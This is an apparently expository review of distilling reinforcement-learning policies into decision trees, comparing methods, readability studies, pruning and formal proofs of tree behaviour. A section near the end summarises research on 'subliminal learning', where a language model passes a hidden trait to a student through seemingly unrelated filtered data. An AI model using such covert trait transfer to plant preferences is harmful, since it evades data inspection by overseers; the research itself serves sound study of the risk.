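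By that measure, copying substantially reduced performance on pendulum and lunar lander, but the imitation method was weak. Marton and colleagues call it a version of DAgger and a simplified VIPER, but the training they describe is closer to behaviour cloning, since each tree learned from 25 teacher episodes, or about 12,500 states. VIPER itself did no better on lunar lander. It cannot handle the continuous forces in their pendulum task, so SYMPOL's largest win over distillation lacks a comparison with a strong imitation method.

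The loss also depends on the teacher. Marton and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers trained by A2C, an older and less stable method than PPO. Both kinds of teacher scored 500 on cart-pole, but the depth-8 students scored 476 with PPO teachers and 223 with A2C teachers. Marton and colleagues suggest that the A2C policies were less settled and therefore harder to copy, though they did not test this.

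Vos and Verwer compared the full VIPER with DTPO, which refits a regression tree in every round using 10,000 steps of experience. The first tree is a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. Suppose this tree is balancing a pole on a cart, and so pushes left half the time. With a step size of 1, a left push that went one standard deviation better than expected gets a target probability of 0.73, and one that went one standard deviation worse gets 0.27. If left pushes went well when the pole leaned left and badly when it leaned right, a regression tree fitted to these targets will tend to split on the pole's angle.

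DTPO keeps the new tree only if it improves the objective. Every ten rounds it also tests a version of the tree that always takes the most probable action, and it returns the best of these versions at the end. DTPO learns the whole tree from scratch each round, so a small batch would make it lose behaviour it had already learned.

Both methods produced trees with at most 16 leaves, and each result is an average over three training runs. The DQN was VIPER's teacher:

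| Task | VIPER | DTPO | DQN | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Cart-pole, pole hanging down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum, two forces | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Robot navigation in three dimensions | 0.0 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
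| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

VIPER had the higher average on ten of the 17 tasks and DTPO on the other seven. VIPER's trees usually performed nearly as well as their teachers. They failed mainly where the DQN teacher had also failed, as in the navigation and tiger tasks. The case for using a teacher therefore depends on the teacher having solved the task.

The pendulum results contradict those of Marton and colleagues. Vos and Verwer's distilled tree scored far higher than their directly trained one, and with only 16 leaves it also scored better than SYMPOL did. The tasks differ, because Vos and Verwer allowed only full force in one direction or the other, so a student had to copy the direction of the push but not its strength. Still, a small distilled tree can evidently control a pendulum. The score of −854 in Marton and colleagues' test is probably due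 more to the continuous forces and the weak imitation method than to a general limit of distillation.

### Labels make the search easier

Andriushchenko and colleagues note that, even with labels, finding the best tree of a given size is NP-hard under several definitions of "best", so no known method solves every case quickly. CART is fast because it builds a reasonable tree instead of searching for the best one. Learning from reward adds a difficulty absent from CART, because every change to the tree also changes the states it reaches.

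*Iterative Bounding MDPs* tries to solve this harder problem with a neural network. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of a task's states, actions, transitions and rewards.) Its method, CUSTARD, adds a decision tree's tests to the available actions. At each step of the original task, the policy receives only a range for each input, initially 0 to 1, instead of the input's value. It can take an ordinary action or, for a small penalty, compare an input with a threshold. If the second input is 0.23 and the threshold is 0.5, that input's range narrows to 0–0.5. After an ordinary action, all ranges return to 0–1.

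Because the network's only input is these ranges, its choices always form a decision tree. A program can write out the tree exactly by following both results of every test, after which the network is no longer needed. The penalty discourages unnecessary tests. In a production-planning task with 128 states, CUSTARD's trees were about four levels deep and VIPER's nearly six, with almost the same return. On a 200-step cart-pole task with trees of depth 2, both methods scored between 199 and 200.

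However, a network that has to behave like a tree can fail to learn even very simple tasks by reward, though ordinary networks are often easy to train this way. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, tried the approach on tasks that a tree of depth 2 solves perfectly, with 16 data points and two inputs. Neither of the two learning algorithms they tested consistently found the best tree. The policy has no memory and can't distinguish states within the same ranges. Kohler and colleagues traced most of the failures to errors in the networks' approximations.

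The number of different ranges also grows quickly with the number of tests. With d inputs, p possible thresholds for each and up to M tests in a row, there can be (2pd)ᴹ ranges. Four inputs, three thresholds for each and five tests give about 8 million.

The same paper has good evidence that labels help. When the task is to classify labelled examples, Kohler and colleagues can reformulate the problem so that nothing is hidden from the learner, and then find the tree with the best balance of size and accuracy. They have no such reformulation for tasks in which actions affect later states.

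With a complete model of the task, a program can search for trees without labels or neural networks. OMDT does this by solving one large optimisation problem, which becomes slow as the number of states grows. SPOT, the method of Xiong and colleagues, splits the problem into rounds. It calculates the value V of every state under the current tree, then looks for the tree that maximises

Σ w(s) × [expected reward + γ × expected V(next state)]

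where w(s) is the weight of state s and the tree's action in s determines the expectations. While V is fixed, each state's term depends only on the action the tree gives it, so separate processors can work on separate states. Like DTPAYNT, SPOT discards a whole family of trees when an upper bound on their value is below that of the best tree so far.

In theory, w(s) is the number of times the current tree visits state s, but Xiong and colleagues set every weight to 1 in their experiments for simplicity. A small tree may then use leaves on states it rarely visits, the same problem that made VIPER's tree fail on the large frozen lake. SPOT is guaranteed to reach the optimum only if a tree of the chosen size can represent an optimal policy.

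Xiong and colleagues tested trees of depth 3 on nine tasks with 256 to 7,958 states, allowing an hour for each. SPOT beat OMDT on five tasks, by at most 4.5%, and did worse on four. They also started SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. On a model of the FireWire protocol, this raised the normalised return from OMDT's 0.05 to 0.64, but on the tiger task it scored 0.65 against OMDT's 0.81. The paper's percentages can mislead, since one gain of 506% is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029 on a scale where the highest score is 1.

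Andriushchenko and colleagues report that DTPAYNT can handle hundreds of thousands of states if a good small tree exists. For one protocol, it found a tree with 10 tests that reached 93% of the optimal performance, while dtcontrol's tree was about 38 times larger. But all three programs need a list of every state and transition, which nobody has for lunar lander or most robots, so the premise about labels is reasonable for such tasks.

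### Is the critic a teacher?

SYMPOL and DTPO both train a neural critic alongside the tree and discard it afterwards. The critic estimates how much return the tree will collect from each state, and training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than this estimate. SYMPOL depends heavily on its critic. When Marton and colleagues replaced the neural critic with a tree that had the same design and settings as the policy, the average normalised score fell from 0.99 to 0.08, and the cart-pole score from 500 to 136. A simple critic with its own settings might have done better, but the result makes it hard to say that SYMPOL works without a black box.

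The critic still differs from a teacher because it estimates how well the student itself will do. At the fork in the road, VIPER's Q-value for the narrow road is 10, because the teacher would drive the rest of the way. SYMPOL's critic learns from the student's own episodes. If the student always fails on the narrow road, the critic's estimate there approaches 0, and training leads the student to the safe road. The critic also starts untrained and chooses no actions, so the tree has no behaviour to copy.

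It can nevertheless mislead the tree, to an extent that depends on one setting. PPO and DTPO estimate the advantage of an action at time t as

Â(t) = δ(t) + γλδ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …, where δ(t) = r(t) + γV(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

V is the critic's estimate, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 (not the teacher weight). If λ is 1 and the sum runs to the end of the episode, the critic's estimates for later states cancel out, leaving the return the tree collected minus V(s(t)). Subtracting V(s(t)) reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. If λ is 0, the sum reduces to one reward and the critic's estimates for two states, so errors in those estimates can push the update in the wrong direction. Vos and Verwer used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. With these values, a reward 20 steps later counts directly for 0.29 of its value, compared with 0.82 when λ is 1, and the critic's estimates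 have to make up the difference.

CUSTARD's critic receives the full state, while the policy receives only ranges. In imitation, this kind of advantage causes the imitation gap. Here it does no harm in principle, because the gradient stays correct as long as the critic's values are those of the restricted policy, as Kohler and colleagues show. The critic can use the extra information to assign a low value to situations where the policy will fail, without demonstrating a solution that the policy cannot carry out.

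A critic trained this way is therefore not a teacher in the sense of a pretrained policy that the student imitates. It would be much closer to one if it kept the Q-values of a finished network, because these describe how well that network would do, not how well the tree would.

### Where a teacher pays

Using a teacher saves the most training steps when a good network already exists. Vos and Verwer used about 15 million steps to train each DTPO tree. VIPER took about 14.7 million, but 10 million of those went into training the DQN that served as its teacher. If the DQN is already trained, VIPER needs only about a third as many steps as DTPO.

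A teacher can also help when exploration is difficult. On the 12×12 frozen lake, the only reward is at the goal, and DTPO's trees reached it in about 15% of episodes. The DQN had found a much better route, and VIPER's trees reached the goal nearly as often as the DQN did. On the navigation task, however, the DQN learned nothing useful, so direct training was the better choice. The teacher's return is therefore worth checking before distillation.

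A policy with large inputs such as images often needs a neural network, although the result may not be very readable. *ReShap* (2026) distils agents that play Atari games into trees whose tests use 16 features extracted by a neural network. The network remains part of the policy, and a threshold on one of its features has no obvious meaning. For lunar lander, the same method uses eight physical quantities, so a person can read the tests directly.

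Small tasks with meaningful inputs and a fast simulator are the best candidates for direct training. SYMPOL took about half a minute per run on four of its five control tasks, so the 60 trials that Marton and colleagues used to choose its settings amounted to roughly half an hour of computing. Lunar lander ran on a slower simulator and took nearly seven minutes per run, or almost seven hours for 60 trials.

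## What can be read and proved in the finished student

People replace the network with a small student policy so that they can understand it, predict what it will do, or prove something about it. Researchers have tested how well small students serve each of these purposes, both with and without human readers.

### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues instead measure a policy's computing time per decision and its size in bytes. A program normally loads a tree or network from a file and queries it with a single command, which runs hidden, optimised array operations. Measured in this form, policies of the same type had almost the same times and sizes, however many parameters they had. Kohler and colleagues therefore *unfold* each policy, rewriting it as plain Python that runs one simple operation after another. For example, the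 linear rule for mountain car becomes three lines that calculate the scores and a few comparisons that find the largest.

After unfolding, trees choose actions faster than small neural networks, but a network can take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. On cart-pole, a network with two layers of 16 units uses all 386 of its parameters to choose each action, while a balanced tree with 64 leaves uses six of its 63 tests.

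Kohler and colleagues tested whether readability reduces return by running the best student of each type for 100 new episodes per task. No type was best on every task. A small network best combined return and readability on lunar lander, and a tree did so in Pong. On lunar lander, students could become simpler up to a point without losing return. In Pong, only students above a certain level of readability solved the game, perhaps because a simple policy is less able to fit accidental details. The number of inputs mattered most for how simple a good student could be. In a statistical model that predicted readability from features of the task, it had 81% of the total importance when readability was measured by computing time and 36% when it was measured by size.

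These measures count operations without regard to their meaning. One path through a tree in *ReShap*, for the game Ms. Pac-Man, amounts to "if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, take action 7". A path of the same length for lunar lander amounts to "if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its turning speed is at most 0.02, fire the main engine". A computer evaluates both equally fast. A reader can see that the lunar lander path describes braking, but can't tell what the Ms. Pac-Man path means because its features have no names.

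Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that the measures agree with earlier user studies, but several of those studies were about classifiers rather than policies. The size measure also fails for a program with a loop that runs a different number of times in each state, because the program's unfolded length then varies with the state.

### What readers can do with a tree

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three cart-pole policies: a tree, a decision list (rules checked in order, where the first that applies gives the action) and a neural network with drastically simplified weights. The participants worked out each policy's action in five states. They were faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as easier to interpret and use. Afterwards they saw the full network, and consistently said they would have abandoned the task if they had been given that network. The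 comparison did not cover how often their answers were right.

A larger study, reported in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021), did measure correct answers. In it, 231 people watched short videos of a simulated car on a highway and predicted what it would do next. Each participant answered four questions without help and four with an explanation of the car's policy. The explanation was a tree, a program made of if-else statements, a written description, or a tidier version of it. By the paper's estimate, people with the tree got 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with either description.

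Participants rated the tidier text as more useful than the tree or the program, and those with little computing experience also predicted better with that text than with the tree. The program contained the same logic as the tree, but several people who were new to programming found it discouraging, and one called it "functionally useless". Unfolded Python is therefore a reasonable common language for measuring policies, but it is a poor guide to how readable they are to someone who does not code.

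The study also shows that ratings are weak evidence of understanding, which matters for research that relies on them. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduces INTERPRETER, a distillation method that turns a teacher into a tree written as Python code. Nineteen machine learning practitioners rated its Pong policy above those of three other methods for interpretability and trust. These raters were specialists, and the evaluation recorded their opinions of the policies but did not test what they could do with them.

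*ReShap* had 50 people trace its Ms. Pac-Man tree. They traced a version pruned to depth three, but the full tree earned the reported return, so a participant could trace the pruned tree perfectly and still be wrong about what the full tree would do. The study is also hard to interpret because the published questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, while the published tree tests feature 13 first.

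All four studies used small policies, and none tested whether a reader could find a fault or foresee how a whole episode would go.

### Cutting a distilled tree down

A tree with more leaves can copy its teacher in more states, but it takes longer to read. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves, far too many to read, and measures how much of each tree can go. These are the average returns before any pruning:

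| Task | Teacher | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Mountain car, continuous force | 94 | 94 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
| Walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The paper attributes the large losses on walker and half-cheetah to the limit on leaves, so on these tasks even a tree too large to read was still too small. For lunar lander, it suggests that the teacher had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better.

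The most successful pruning method removes the parts of the tree that the policy seldom uses:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Measure the smaller tree's return. If it has fallen too far, undo the removal, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which changes nothing in the tree's behaviour, and count again.

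Step 3 is needed because some rarely visited nodes handle critical states. The method limits both the loss in one step and the total loss. Suppose the original tree scores 500, a step may lose at most 25 points, and no tree may score below 400. A tree that scores 490 can then shrink to one that scores as low as 465, but a tree that scores 410 can lose only 10 points.

On most tasks, return declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply once the tree became too small. The cart-pole tree could shrink to six leaves without losing return. The paper gives more detail for lunar lander with continuous thrust:

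| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 |
| 654 | 219 |
| 126 | 164 |
| 116 | 138 |
| 32 | 206 |
| 29 | 185 |

With 32 leaves, the tree kept 87% of its original return and scored above 200, the usual threshold for solving the task. It also did better than trees with almost four times as many leaves. Some of that advantage is probably chance, since returns varied widely between episodes, but removing a harmful branch can also improve a policy.

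This procedure checks return but not agreement with the teacher, so the 32-leaf tree is a good candidate to replace the network but may describe it poorly. *ReShap* shows how far agreement and return can diverge. On lunar lander with a DQN teacher, a tree agreed with the teacher in 78% of states and earned 46% of the teacher's return, while a logistic regression, a kind of linear rule, agreed in only 73% of states and earned 198%.

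Another way to keep trees small is to allow more expressive tests. INTERPRETER's trees can test the difference between two inputs, such as the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle, which is still easy to understand. With 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat their teachers in six of eight Atari games, while trees limited to single-input tests fell far short of the teachers even with many nodes. But the method failed to control two of the four simulated robots, walker and hopper.

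### Proving what a tree will do

A formal proof covers every state in a region, including those that test episodes never reach. One property that Bastani and colleagues checked in VIPER's trees is *robustness*, meaning how far all the inputs can change at once before the policy's action might change. This is easy to calculate for a tree because each leaf covers a box-shaped region. Suppose the current state is x = 3 and y = 4.5, and a leaf with a different action covers all states with x ≤ 2 and y ≥ 5. To get there, x has to fall by 1 and y has to rise by 0.5, so the distance is 1, the larger of the two. A program calculates this distance for every leaf with a different action, and the smallest is the robustness at the current state.

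For VIPER's 769-node Pong tree, the calculation took under 3 seconds per state. Bastani and colleagues compared this with Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, on the same five states. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. Its answers were precise only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The calculation takes longer on larger trees, and the 7,967-node tree from plain DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

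The network in this comparison used the same seven numbers as the tree and was separate from VIPER's teacher, which played from screen images. Kohler and colleagues also object that the two programs differ too much for their running times to reveal much about the policies. When they used a single, newer program to check small networks of different sizes, the time still rose exponentially as the networks became less readable by their measures.

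A robust policy can still play badly. A policy that always moves the paddle up, for example, is perfectly robust but loses nearly every point. For the simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues therefore tried to prove the more useful property that their 31-node tree never misses the ball.

The ball bounces off the walls and the paddle without losing speed. Assuming it moves at least 1 unit up or down per step, it needs at most 40 steps to cross the 20-unit-high field and come back. To prove that the game never ends, it is then enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half and moving down is always on its way up again within 40 steps, because the same argument applies each time the ball comes down.

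To check this, they divided the states into regions where one linear formula describes both the tree's action and the movement of the ball and paddle. The claim then becomes a long combination of linear inequalities. Z3, a solver for such problems, searches for a starting state for which the claim is false. If it shows that no such state exists, the claim is proved.

Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The tree had survived every ordinary test game, so those games had not revealed the fault. Bastani and colleagues examined the losing start, found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, and added one node at the top of the tree that takes a safer action there. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem. Each check took under 5 seconds.

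A proof attempt can also expose a weakness in the teacher. On cart-pole, both the network and its tree scored a perfect 200, but neither was *stable*. A stable policy always brings the cart and pole to rest in the target position, while the reward had only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues switched to a different teacher, a controller calculated from the equations of motion, and distilled it into a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf. They proved that this tree is stable whenever all four state numbers start within 0.03 of zero.

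### What the proofs assume

The proofs about Pong and cart-pole depend above all on a known model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues had the exact rules of the simplified Pong but no equations for the Atari version, so for Atari they could check only the tree's robustness, which is a property of the policy alone. They argue that models are available for most real robots, but a proof applies to a real machine only to the extent that the model of it is accurate.

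Even with a model of the physics, the proofs required simplifications. For another cart-pole tree, which moves the cart to the right, the proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten steps from starts close to upright, and it uses a linear approximation of the physics. The stability proof also uses an approximation, though a more accurate one.

Someone must also decide what to prove. Kohler and colleagues suggest asking whether a lunar lander policy ever pushes toward the ground when the craft is already low, but they consider finding questions that cover every risk an open problem. Answering this question doesn't require a model, but if the answer is yes, a model or further testing is needed to find out whether the lander can reach such a state.

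### A tree that followed the wall

Reading a policy can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. Marton and colleagues used SYMPOL, their method for learning trees directly from reward, to train a tree on a small grid world called DistShift. The agent has to get past lava to reach a goal, and the lava and the goal never move during training. The tree solved the task every time.

The tree's tests showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. It kept an empty square on the agent's left, which in this layout makes the agent follow the wall, and it avoided stepping into lava but had not learned to go around it. Marton and colleagues predicted from the tree that the agent would get stuck if they moved the goal and the lava, and it did. They then trained a new tree on randomly varied layouts. The new tree solved them, and one of its tests recognises the goal.

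This is good evidence that a tree can reveal when a policy hasn't learned the intended task, but the conditions were favourable. DistShift was designed to expose this kind of failure, so Marton and colleagues knew what to look for. The tree also had no teacher, so the mistake could not have come from one.

### Would a distilled tree show its teacher's error?

In Pong, networks often learn to track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the heights of the two are 99.9% correlated. INTERPRETER's distilled Pong policy used the opponent's height in one of its six tests. Kohler and colleagues replaced it by hand with the ball's height. The edited policy played as well as before, and it no longer got worse when the opponent stood still after returning the ball.

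They also edited a policy for Seaquest, in which a submarine is supposed to rescue divers. The game gives no reward for picking up a diver, so neither the network nor the distilled program brought divers to the surface. One added line, which sends the submarine up depending on a diver's position, raised the share of cases with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. Earlier research had identified the problems in both games, so these examples show that distilled programs are easy to correct, but not that readers would have found the errors unaided.

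A distilled tree can also mislead readers about its teacher. When two inputs are 99.9% correlated, a tree learner can use either one with almost the same accuracy, even if the teacher relies on the other. The Pong tree's use of the opponent's height is therefore a reason to suspect that the network uses it too, but only a test with a motionless opponent can confirm this.

An experiment with crop fertiliser shows the same problem when the teacher's rule is known. An expert's policy applied 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting. INTERPRETER's tree reproduced every action, but none of its tests uses the day alone. Its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen and compares the result with −17.5. An agricultural expert confirmed that the tree's inputs make sense, but someone who had only the tree would conclude that the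 teacher was responding to nitrogen levels, when it was applying fertiliser on fixed days.

A tree can have faults that its teacher lacks. In the simplified Pong, the original network did not lose from the start from which the tree lost, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out that it would lose from others.

Marton and colleagues doubt that a distilled tree would be a reliable guide in DistShift, because distillation often loses information. On this task, though, the distilled trees lost no return, scoring 0.952 and 0.954 against their neural teacher's 0.951. A tree could still misrepresent the network's rule, because following the wall and seeking the goal lead to the same moves as long as the layout never changes. The tree learner may pick the wrong rule from a recording of those moves. More rounds of DAgger in the same layout would not help much, because the goal would still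 be in the same corner. Finding out which rule the network follows requires moving the goal and seeing where the network goes.

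## When the teacher can be discarded

A tree that controls an agent by itself may still depend on the network it came from. Discarding a teacher can mean four different things, and each has its own test:

| The teacher no longer… | Test |
|---|---|
| chooses actions | Run the student alone and measure its return in the states it reaches |
| affects the training objective | Set the teacher weight to zero, continue training, and see whether the return holds |
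| labels new states | Add another batch of labels and see whether the student improves |
| supports the case for safety | Delete every result that relies on the teacher and see whether the case still stands |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a kickstarting schedule ends with a teacher weight of zero, so the teacher no longer affects training. But if the developers argue that the student is safe because it nearly always agrees with the well-tested teacher, the safety case still depends on the teacher.

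*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) trains decision trees to set the heating and cooling temperatures in a simulated building with five zones. The teacher is a planner that uses a learned black-box model to predict the temperature. It tries 1,000 random sequences of settings and takes the first setting of the best sequence. Its choices vary so much between runs that An and colleagues repeat the planning for each situation and use the most frequent choice as the label. The finished tree runs without the planner, but part of the evidence for its safety comes from the same black-box model.

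### Testing the student alone

A high average return can hide rare disasters, so safety tests should also count failures. Suppose a student completes 300 test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The test therefore puts the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

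The calculation holds only for independent episodes under the conditions of the test. Suppose one episode in 1,000 includes a strong gust of wind, and the student fails in all of those episodes but no others. A set of 300 episodes has a 74% chance of containing no gusts, so this student would usually get a perfect result. Testers would need to include gusts deliberately to find this failure reliably.

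If the developers tested many candidates and kept the best, the student that passes also needs to be tested on new episodes. If 50 students each fail in 2% of episodes, there is an 11% chance that at least one completes 300 episodes without a failure.

Agreement with the teacher is most informative in critical states. A student that matches its teacher in 99% of 10,000 recorded states could still be wrong in 100 critical ones. However, some disagreements are improvements, as when the student takes the safe road at the fork. A fairer test is to run two episodes from the disputed state, one starting with the teacher's action and one with the student's, and have the student choose all later actions in both. At the fork, the student's choice does better in this test.

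Rare states need a separate check because a policy can earn a high return in testing without ever using its rules for them. Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025), in *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller*, fitted three trees to a network that controlled the air supply in a simulated office building. One rule, which sets the supply water to 14 °C, came from an episode with the network in control. The rule never applied when the trees were in control, so their good energy results don't show whether it works. Counting how many test states reach each leaf reveals such gaps.

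Plotting the student's performance against the number of labels can show whether more labels would help. An and colleagues did this for Pittsburgh and Tucson, and in both climates performance levelled off within about 100 labels. The trees kept growing after that, so further labels made them harder to read without improving their performance. A plateau shows only that more labels of the same kind won't help, and labels for situations missing from the data still might.

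### Proofs that do not need the teacher

An and colleagues proved two properties of their trees. The tree must choose a setting above the current temperature when a room is too cold, and below the current temperature when the room is too warm. A program uses the path to each leaf to work out which inputs reach it, then checks the leaf's setting. All 599 leaves of the Pittsburgh tree passed. In the Tucson tree, 88 of 1,646 leaves failed, and the program changed their settings to the middle of the comfortable range.

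This proof uses neither the teacher nor a model of the building, because it concerns only the tree's output. But it may have a gap, because the published pseudocode appears to check a leaf only if all its inputs lie outside the comfortable range. It could therefore miss a leaf that covers both cold and comfortable rooms.

A third requirement, that a comfortable room stays comfortable, depends on how the building responds. An and colleagues used the learned model to estimate the probability of meeting this requirement, and got 94.6% for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson. These figures are for one 15-minute step, and a 5% risk per step adds up over a day. The same model produced the labels. If it underestimates how fast the building loses heat, the planner will choose settings that are too low, and those settings will pass the check. An and colleagues also ran the trees in EnergyPlus, a detailed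 building simulator, and that evidence does not rely on the learned model's predictions.

### Does the student's origin matter?

One could argue that a student's origin no longer matters once people have read it and proved the properties they need. Suppose an engineer writes a four-leaf tree for cart-pole by hand, and VIPER extracts the same tree from a neural network. The two trees push the cart the same way in every state, and any theorem about one is true of the other. A reader who understands all four leaves learns nothing more about the tree's behaviour from knowing where it came from.

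Now suppose the two identical trees have 1,646 leaves, and the reader has checked 50. The origin is now evidence about the rest. A hand-written tree may contain typing errors and forgotten cases. A distilled tree may contain actions that worked only because of a flaw in the simulator, or guesses in regions with few examples. It may also be better than anything an engineer could write, because the teacher practised for millions of steps. If C stands for the results of the checks, the argument from reading and proof requires

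P(fault | C, origin) = P(fault | C)

The teacher can be discarded when the checks settle whether the fault exists. Otherwise, it may still be needed. A tree's origin affects its behaviour only through what is in the tree. If a reader knew that the two large trees were identical, they could use the evidence from both origins for either tree.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on how complete the checks are, and there are three reasons to doubt that they are complete. First, readers look only for faults they can imagine. The solver found the losing start in Pong only because Bastani and colleagues had asked whether the paddle ever misses the ball.

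Another problem is that nobody reads large trees in full. About 5% of the leaves in the Tucson tree were faulty, so a person who checked 20 leaves at random would have had about a one in three chance of finding no fault. An automatic check of every leaf solves this problem for the properties it covers.

The third reason is that a student can copy its teacher's errors, as the crashes in PROPEL's racing tests suggested. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a less obvious case with Metis, a system that uses VIPER's weights to turn neural network controllers into trees. One teacher, Pensieve, chooses the bitrate for every few seconds of a streamed video. On a connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice is always 2,850, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. The tree oscillated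 in the same way.

The tree was easier to correct than the network. Meng and colleagues repeated examples of the neglected qualities until each made up about 1% of the training data, then fitted a new tree, which scored about 1% better than Pensieve on average. They had noticed the problem by counting how often the controller chose each quality. Such counts are a useful check on any student because they can reveal patterns that are hard to see in single branches.

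Despite these objections, the argument for discarding the teacher holds for a four-leaf tree with a complete list of requirements, but it fails for most trees with hundreds of leaves, where the teacher's training and known faults remain relevant to the safety case.

### Hidden traits in training data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In the procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction, and afterwards it is more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

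Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only when the teacher and student started from the same trained network, or base model. Their explanation is that training a student to match the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated data, moves its weights in a similar direction to the change that gave the teacher the trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested this with a skill, counting letters. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved from about 27% to 60% accuracy by training on the teacher's answers to general instructions. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control.

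Later experiments weaken the condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between small language models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. With the number lists, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model were more likely to name the chosen animal than any control student was, compared with 19% of students when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed. Among these students, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points with a shared base model and 0.8 without one.

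Tang and colleagues also had students write their own text while the teacher supplied probabilities for each next word, as in DAgger-style training. Traits again passed between different models, and sharing a base model did not consistently help. Part of the signal was not well hidden, since transfer fell sharply when they removed the animals' names from the words compared in the training loss.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it largely disappeared if the student's general instructions changed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a different model.

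An ordinary decision tree should not be vulnerable to this mechanism. CART builds the tree from scratch, so it shares no starting weights with the teacher. The tree also has no hidden internal representation, so a trait can affect its behaviour only through its tests and leaves, all of which are in the printout. The leaves can still contain bad actions copied from the teacher, and a reader can miss them. For students with neural parts, the experiments are a good reason to test the finished system as well as inspect its training data.

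### Neural networks that stay in use

A decision tree needs meaningful inputs, and when the raw input is an image, a neural network usually has to supply them. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) automates this step with a method called iTRACE. For a skiing game, a vision-language model proposed features such as the positions of the skier and the next gate, then wrote code to extract them. A smaller network learned to produce the same values quickly, and a decision tree learned from reward to choose actions based on them.

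The tree no longer needs its neural teacher, but a black-box network still supplies its inputs at every step. A proof that the skier always turns toward the gate applies to the gate's reported position, which may be wrong. VIPER's robustness calculation can help. If, for example, it shows that the tree's action in a given state stays the same as long as no input changes by 3 pixels or more, then network errors of at most 2 pixels cannot change that action. Establishing the network's maximum error is harder, especially for unusual images.

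The teacher can also be partly removed by letting the student act in most states and the teacher take over in hard ones. Even if takeovers are rare, the system still depends heavily on the teacher. If the student hands over at 1% of steps, independently of one another, more than 99% of 500-step episodes include at least one takeover. The teacher also acts where mistakes are likely to do the most harm, so the safety case has to cover both the teacher and the rule for handing over.

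The reverse arrangement, which keeps the complex policy and adds a safe fallback, is easier to defend. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024) tested a learned controller for home energy use with a safety layer that can fall back on a policy known in advance to be safe. The complex policy can then improve performance without safety depending on it alone.

### Keeping the teacher for later changes

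Razzano and colleagues point out that their extracted rules are static and specific to one building. A sensible compromise is to stop using the teacher but keep a copy to label new data if conditions change.

The teacher's labels may still be useful after the system or its goal changes, depending on what changed. If a cart-pole is pushed harder than before, a teacher trained on large pole angles can label the new states. If someone fits a longer pole, the teacher may need more training first. If the goal changes, for example from saving energy to saving money at hourly prices, the teacher's labels are for the wrong objective.

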